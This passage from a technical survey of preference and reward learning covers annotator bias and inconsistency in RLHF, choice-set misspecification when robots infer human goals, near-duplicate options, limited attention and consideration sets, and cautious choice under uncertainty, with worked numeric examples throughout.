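Another approach lets the assumed consistency vary from one judgment to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, multiply the gap between the two scores by a number β. They set β separately for each comparison, using a language model's estimate D of the chance that a cognitive bias affected the pick:

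$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k[\theta - D])}$$

Here θ is the level of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a pick with a 20 per cent chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80 per cent chance gets 0.05 and hardly affects the scores.

In the main test, simulated annotators preferred the biased answer to the correct one three times out of four. A language model trained in the usual way then gave the correct answer 2 per cent of the time, down from 42 per cent before training. When trained with varying β, the model gave the correct answer 68 per cent of the time.

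That is a large improvement, but the conditions were favourable. Every question had a correct answer, and the researchers used some of those answers to tune the method. The method also worked only where the judging model could detect the bias. The gain over ordinary training was more than 80 points for biases the model detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, and at most 1 point for those it detected with less than 55 per cent accuracy.

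Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism. In the headache example, a judging model that treated the wish for a warning as a bias would remove most of the influence of 40 per cent of annotators. They reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological research has found them to be less rational. This is a reasonable approach to errors in judging probability, but it is of little use when annotators disagree about values.

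Dropping unreliable annotators can make a large difference too. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset about harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency skews results in a particular direction. But inconsistent annotators may also have different values from the others, in which case removing them changes whose opinions count as well as the amount of noise.

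| Remedy | What it needs | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | Only the usual comparisons | The developer must still choose a rule for using the range |
| Separate rewards for groups | Who made each judgment | Less data per group; no answer to conflicts between groups |
| Best-of-three choices | New data, and more reading per judgment | Little gain over the logit so far; possible choice-set effects |
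| Response times | Accurate timing of each decision | Confuses reading time and haste with strength of preference |
| Varying consistency | A reliable detector of bias | Lets the detector overrule people |

Best-of-three data also bring back a problem from the camera experiment, since a correlated probit can misread a choice-set effect as a correlation.

### When the simple model is good enough

There are good arguments for Bradley–Terry. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model ranks answers by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer. Ordinary lapses of attention may come close to meeting this condition. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many tasks meet the conditions for valid feedback, particularly when one answer is clearly better. If nearly everyone prefers a correct proof to a wrong one, it doesn't matter much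 how the model combines their judgments.

It also predicts well. In Bakshi and colleagues' data, correcting for related models left the leaderboard almost unchanged, with no model moving more than three places. The correction reduced the average prediction penalty by only about 0.1 per cent, mostly by predicting ties better. More flexible models with hundreds of parameters did worse than this correction.

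The leaderboard is stable partly because about 89 per cent of the votes are between unrelated models. But the scores get the comparison wrong when a company wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. The company can avoid this problem without a better scoring model by collecting direct votes between the two versions. About 260 votes would typically estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points.

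Accuracy in predicting picks is a weak test of a reward model, though. Wu corrupted labels in the training data and found that the reward signal had lost half its strength by the time between a sixth and a third of them were wrong, while the usual measure of accuracy had hardly changed. In the headache example, the fitted scores predict 67 per cent of picks correctly, which is close to the 73 per cent maximum for any method that ignores who is choosing. Yet a chatbot trained to write the highest-scoring answer would give B every time, even though most annotators prefer A.

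## Inferring preferences when the choice set is unknown

When an annotator compares two chatbot answers, the developer knows the choice set because both answers are on the annotator's screen. A robot that learns what someone wants by watching them in the kitchen records only what they did, so its designers have to assume what else the person could have done.

Suppose the robot's program starts with two equally likely hypotheses about her tastes:

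| | Weight of tea | Weight of coffee | Weight of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a tea lover | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| She is a coffee lover | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose a program sees a woman take tea, having started with equal probabilities that she is a tea lover or a coffee lover. If she could have had either drink, a tea lover would take tea with probability 0.8 and a coffee lover with probability 0.2, so the program's belief that she is a tea lover rises from 0.50 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 0.80. But if the coffee had run out and her only alternative was water, a tea lover would take tea with probability 0.8 and a coffee lover with probability 0.5, so the belief should be 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62.

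More data can make the error worse. Suppose she is a coffee lover, the coffee has run out for ten days, and she takes tea on five of them and water on the other five. A program that accounts for the missing coffee would assign a 90 per cent probability to her being a coffee lover. If a program instead treats all three drinks as available, the days when she took water don't change its estimate, because both hypotheses give water the same probability. Each cup of tea multiplies the odds that she is a tea lover by four, so the program ends up assigning a 99.9 per cent probability to her being a tea lover, which is wrong.

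### Five ways to get the choice set wrong

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) named this problem in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye and she never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

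Freedman and colleagues classify errors by how the assumed set overlaps with the real one and whether the best option in either set was really available to the person. The hotel prices below are invented examples of each class for a traveller who always books the cheapest room she can get. The last column gives results from their experiments.

| Class | Assumed options | Real options | She books | Average regret in the experiments |
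|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | £100, £150 | £100, £150, £200 | £100 | 0.04 |
| A2 | £100, £150, £200 | £100, £150 | £100 | −0.04 |
| A3 | £100, £150 | £100, £200 | £100 | −0.001 |
| B2 | £100, £200, £300 | £200, £300 | £200 | 0.23 |
| B3 | £100, £150, £200 | £200, £300 | £200 | 2.06 |

There is no class B1, because an assumed set inside the real one can't contain an option the person didn't have. The classification also leaves out cases where the person picks something outside the assumed set, since that choice immediately shows the assumed set is wrong.

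In the experiments, a simulated person showed a simulated robot a route across a grid of 400 squares, some of them covered in lava. She always showed the best route in her real set. The robot used the logit formula and the assumed set to infer how much she minded lava and long journeys. *Regret* is how much worse the robot then performs, by her standards, than it would have with the real set. Regret can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes moves the inference closer to the truth by chance. The researchers tested each class on 24 random pairs of sets.

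The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The high average for B3 comes from a few runs with very high regret, and the worst accounts for about half of the total.

The hotel example shows how an inference can go this wrong. The traveller took the £200 room because the alternative cost £300. In the B3 row, the assumed set leaves out the £300 room and includes two cheaper ones, so she appears to have picked the most expensive room. An observer would naturally infer that she likes paying more, when she actually prefers to pay less. In the B2 row, the assumed set includes the £300 room, so her choice still gives some evidence that she minds high prices.

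Freedman and colleagues prove that A1 and A2 errors cancel out in expectation under certain conditions. Suppose the person would choose the same option from the real set as from the assumed one. If the two sets are swapped, her choice stays the same, and the robot now gains whatever it lost by the error. So if both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

Those conditions are demanding, since designers would have to overestimate people's options exactly as often as they underestimate them. In practice they probably overestimate more often, because they forget what people can't do or don't notice. In the researchers' one test of a realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the square marked as the goal, which ruled out a route that avoided all the lava. She demonstrated a long route through some lava, and the program treated this as rejecting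 the safe one. The result was bad, with a regret of 0.67.

### Whether to assume too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. The apparent benefit of A2 errors only weakly supports this suggestion, because the average of −0.04 is well within one standard error (about 0.1) of zero.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The controls are so awkward that she cannot avoid spilling at least three quarters of the coffee. A program that assumes she could have made the arm move in any way, including one that kept the cup upright, will infer that she wants to spill coffee.

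They prove that when a person always picks the best option she has, a program that assumes she has more options than she does can become certain of the wrong goal, while one that assumes she has fewer at worst learns nothing. For example, if the kitchen robot's program assumed that tea was the only drink available, its belief would stay at 0.50.

Their own program builds the assumed choice set by generating worse versions of the person's demonstration. It adds random slips, removes some of the joystick commands, or holds each command for longer. The real demonstration spills less coffee than these versions, so the program infers that she wants the cup upright. Ten students tested it on three tasks that the controls prevented them from doing properly. It estimated their goals more accurately than a program that assumed any movement was possible, and the students rated it more highly.

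The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. The serious errors come from including better options the person didn't have, such as the £100 room, and from leaving out worse ones she turned down, such as the £300 room. Jonnavittula and Losey's small sets avoid both. But their method can't distinguish someone who is unable to do better from someone who doesn't mind the result. A user who is happy to spill a little coffee would also spill less than clumsier versions of her movement would, so the program would infer that she wants to spill none.

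### Near-identical paths

A robot arm can move a cup across a table in infinitely many ways, so researchers usually represent its options with a sample of paths, many of them almost the same. The logit model treats each one as a separate option, as it does with the red and blue buses.

Near-copies distort inferences as well as predictions. Suppose the kitchen robot's program assumes that the shelf held ten almost identical teas and one coffee, and the person takes one of the teas. A tea lover would pick that particular tea with probability 4/41, and a coffee lover with probability 1/14, so the program's estimate of the probability that she is a tea lover rises only to 0.58. It should rise to 0.80, because she still chose a tea over the coffee. The program learns less from her choice only because its designer listed more teas.

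Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each path's weight by its total similarity to all the paths in the set, including itself:

$$P(i, S) = \frac{w_i \,/ \sum_{k \in S} s(i,k)}{\sum_{j \in S} \left( w_j \,/ \sum_{k \in S} s(j,k) \right)}$$

The similarity s(i, k) is 1 for identical paths and close to 0 for very different ones. Ten identical teas each have a total similarity of 10, so together they count as one tea, and the belief returns to 0.80.

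Bobu and colleagues report that the corrected model explained people's behaviour better than the logit in a user study. But the program has to compare every path with every other, and someone has to decide what counts as similar. Distance alone isn't enough, because two paths a centimetre apart can have different effects if only one of them knocks over a glass.

### Options that people overlook

If a shopper doesn't notice the cheaper peanuts on the shelf, they are still in her choice set. Economists call the options she weighs up her *consideration set*, though some also use "choice set" for this. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* gives search costs, brand loyalty and limited mental capacity as reasons why the consideration set might be smaller than the full range. A stock list shows what a shopper could have bought but not what she considered.

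Without some assumption about attention, choices reveal nothing about preferences. Suppose 70 per cent of a café's customers order tea and 30 per cent order coffee. Perhaps 70 per cent noticed only the tea and 30 per cent noticed only the coffee. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) points out that this kind of explanation can fit any choice data, whatever the customers prefer. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that the same hidden traits may shape both what people like and what they notice. For example, someone who dislikes coffee may never read that part of the menu.

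Attention can even cause violations of regularity. Suppose a customer ranks A above B and B above C, but often overlooks A. When the shelf holds A and B, she notices both half the time and only B the other half, so she picks A 50 per cent of the time. The shop then puts C next to A, which draws her attention to that end of the shelf. She now notices all three products 80 per cent of the time and only B the other 20 per cent. She therefore picks A 80 per cent of the time, as if C were a decoy, although her ranking hasn't changed.

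A modest assumption about attention makes it possible to infer some preferences. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, follow Cattaneo and others in assuming that removing an option never makes a person less likely to consider any particular group of the remaining options. The customer obeys this rule. If she preferred C to A, she would pick A only when she had overlooked C. Removing C can't make her less likely to consider any group of the remaining options, so it couldn't lower A's share. But A's share falls from 80 to 50 per cent when C is removed, so she must prefer A to C.

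The same choices don't show whether she prefers A to B. Kashaev and Aguiar also assume that the mix of preferences stays the same across choice sets, and they need data from more than one set. Researchers can then test the model statistically. In simulations, *Revealed Attentional Interference* used similar restrictions to rule out many wrong rankings and recover much of the correct one from limited data.

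Researchers can learn more about consideration and preferences if they make stronger assumptions. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) specifies a formula for how people come to consider each set. It can then estimate consideration exactly from ordinary choice data, and can estimate preferences to the same extent that a random utility model could if people considered everything. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) allows almost any pattern of attention but restricts tastes. Its main assumption is roughly that, for any two options, people above some level of risk aversion prefer the safer one and people below it prefer the riskier one. It also needs something that changes the value of the options independently of people's tastes, as prices might.

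### Two answers and too little attention

People can also overlook a difference between two options that are both in front of them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies this to the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. In Xing's model, the probability that an annotator picks answer y over answer y′ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-[\eta + \beta\Delta])}$$

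Here Δ is how much better y is by the standards the developer wants annotators to apply, once they have considered everything relevant. The attention multiplier β is non-negative and can vary between pairs. The default η covers tendencies unrelated to the true difference, such as favouring whichever answer comes first.

The scale problem can therefore affect each pair differently. If y is better by 0.2 and the difference is obvious (β = 1), annotators pick it 55 per cent of the time. They pick it just as often if it is better by 4 but the other answer's flaw is hard to spot (β = 0.05). The Bradley–Terry model treats both pairs as near-ties, which is worrying if the hidden flaw is dangerous.

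The formula is loosely based on *rational inattention*, the economic theory that people weigh the benefit of looking more closely against the effort. The theory implies this exact formula only in special cases, so Xing treats the formula as a working assumption.

Uneven attention can put the wrong answer first even when most annotators are right about every pair. This example uses Xing's numbers, with answers A, B and C worth 2, 1 and 0, and no defaults:

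| Pair | True difference | Attention (β) | Picked the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

On average, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 64 per cent, because B's advantage over C is so easy to see. If the pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. The headache example had the same outcome because annotators disagreed, but here it can happen even if they all have the same tastes.

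Xing also proves that if every pair can have its own default, any values for the answers fit any set of comparisons, so neither more data nor a better model would help identify the values. This result depends heavily on the defaults, because without them the proof allows only values whose order agrees with the majority in each pair. In the table, following the majorities gives the correct ranking of A, B, C. Developers can cancel out some defaults, for example by randomly swapping which answer appears first, though a liking for long answers is harder to remove.

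Inattention also makes each judgment less informative. Suppose a developer knows that two answers differ by 4 and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of misidentifying the better one. Xing's lower bound on the number of judgments needed is more than 80 when β = 0.05, but when β = 1 it doesn't rule out one judgment being enough.

Xing tested whether a single score for each model could explain real comparisons, using 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena and leaving out ties. Departures from the Luce product rule, which any set of Bradley–Terry scores obeys, made up 4.2 per cent of the total variation, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where the rule held (p = 0.008). The evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

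So a single score fits these votes very closely, but probably not exactly. The votes don't show that attention is the reason for the mismatch. Xing acknowledges that pooling different voters and prompts could also cause it, and so could the similarity between related models that Bakshi and colleagues found on the same site.

### Data that could fill the gap

A record showing that the coffee had run out would have prevented the kitchen robot's mistake by giving it the right choice set. For choices on a screen, a company can record which options it displayed and whether the person scrolled far enough to see them, but this doesn't show which ones she noticed.

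Eye tracking and response times come closer to measuring attention. Xing analysed data from 25 people who together made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The sensitivity of their choices to the true difference in closeness varied sixfold between people. Response times indicated the size of that difference, averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences, whereas the choices carried almost no information about it. Looking at one bar for an extra second went with about as large a shift in the odds of choosing it as its being one step closer to the target, although people may look longer at what they already favour.

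Xing suggests that response times could help distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that people missed. The bars don't test this, because nothing about them was hidden. An annotator who overlooks a subtle error may take just as long as one comparing two equally good answers.

Researchers can also direct people's attention instead of measuring it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) asked 12 people to compare pairs of movements by a simulated robot arm carrying a mug. In some conditions, people first received an instruction to focus on the feature the program was uncertain about, such as the distance to a laptop. The program then treated their answers as depending only on that feature. With these instructions, the program learned people's assigned goals significantly better, and people found the questions easier to answer.

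The researchers had told the program which feature was uncertain, so the study doesn't show whether it could have identified that feature without being told. Narrowing people's attention also loses information, because someone who considers only the distance to the laptop doesn't reveal how much it matters compared with keeping the mug upright. In Merker and colleagues' simulations with one uncertain feature, the instructions helped with the first few questions, but performance then declined.

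When no further data are available, a system can still choose cautiously. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes picking the action whose worst result, across all the goals that fit the data, is best. Suppose the kitchen robot can't rule out either hypothesis and has to order one box of drinks. A box of tea is worth 4 to a tea lover and 1 to a coffee lover, a box of coffee is worth the reverse, and a mixed box is worth 2.5 to either. The robot should order the mixed box, because its worst result is 2.5, compared with 1 for each of the others.
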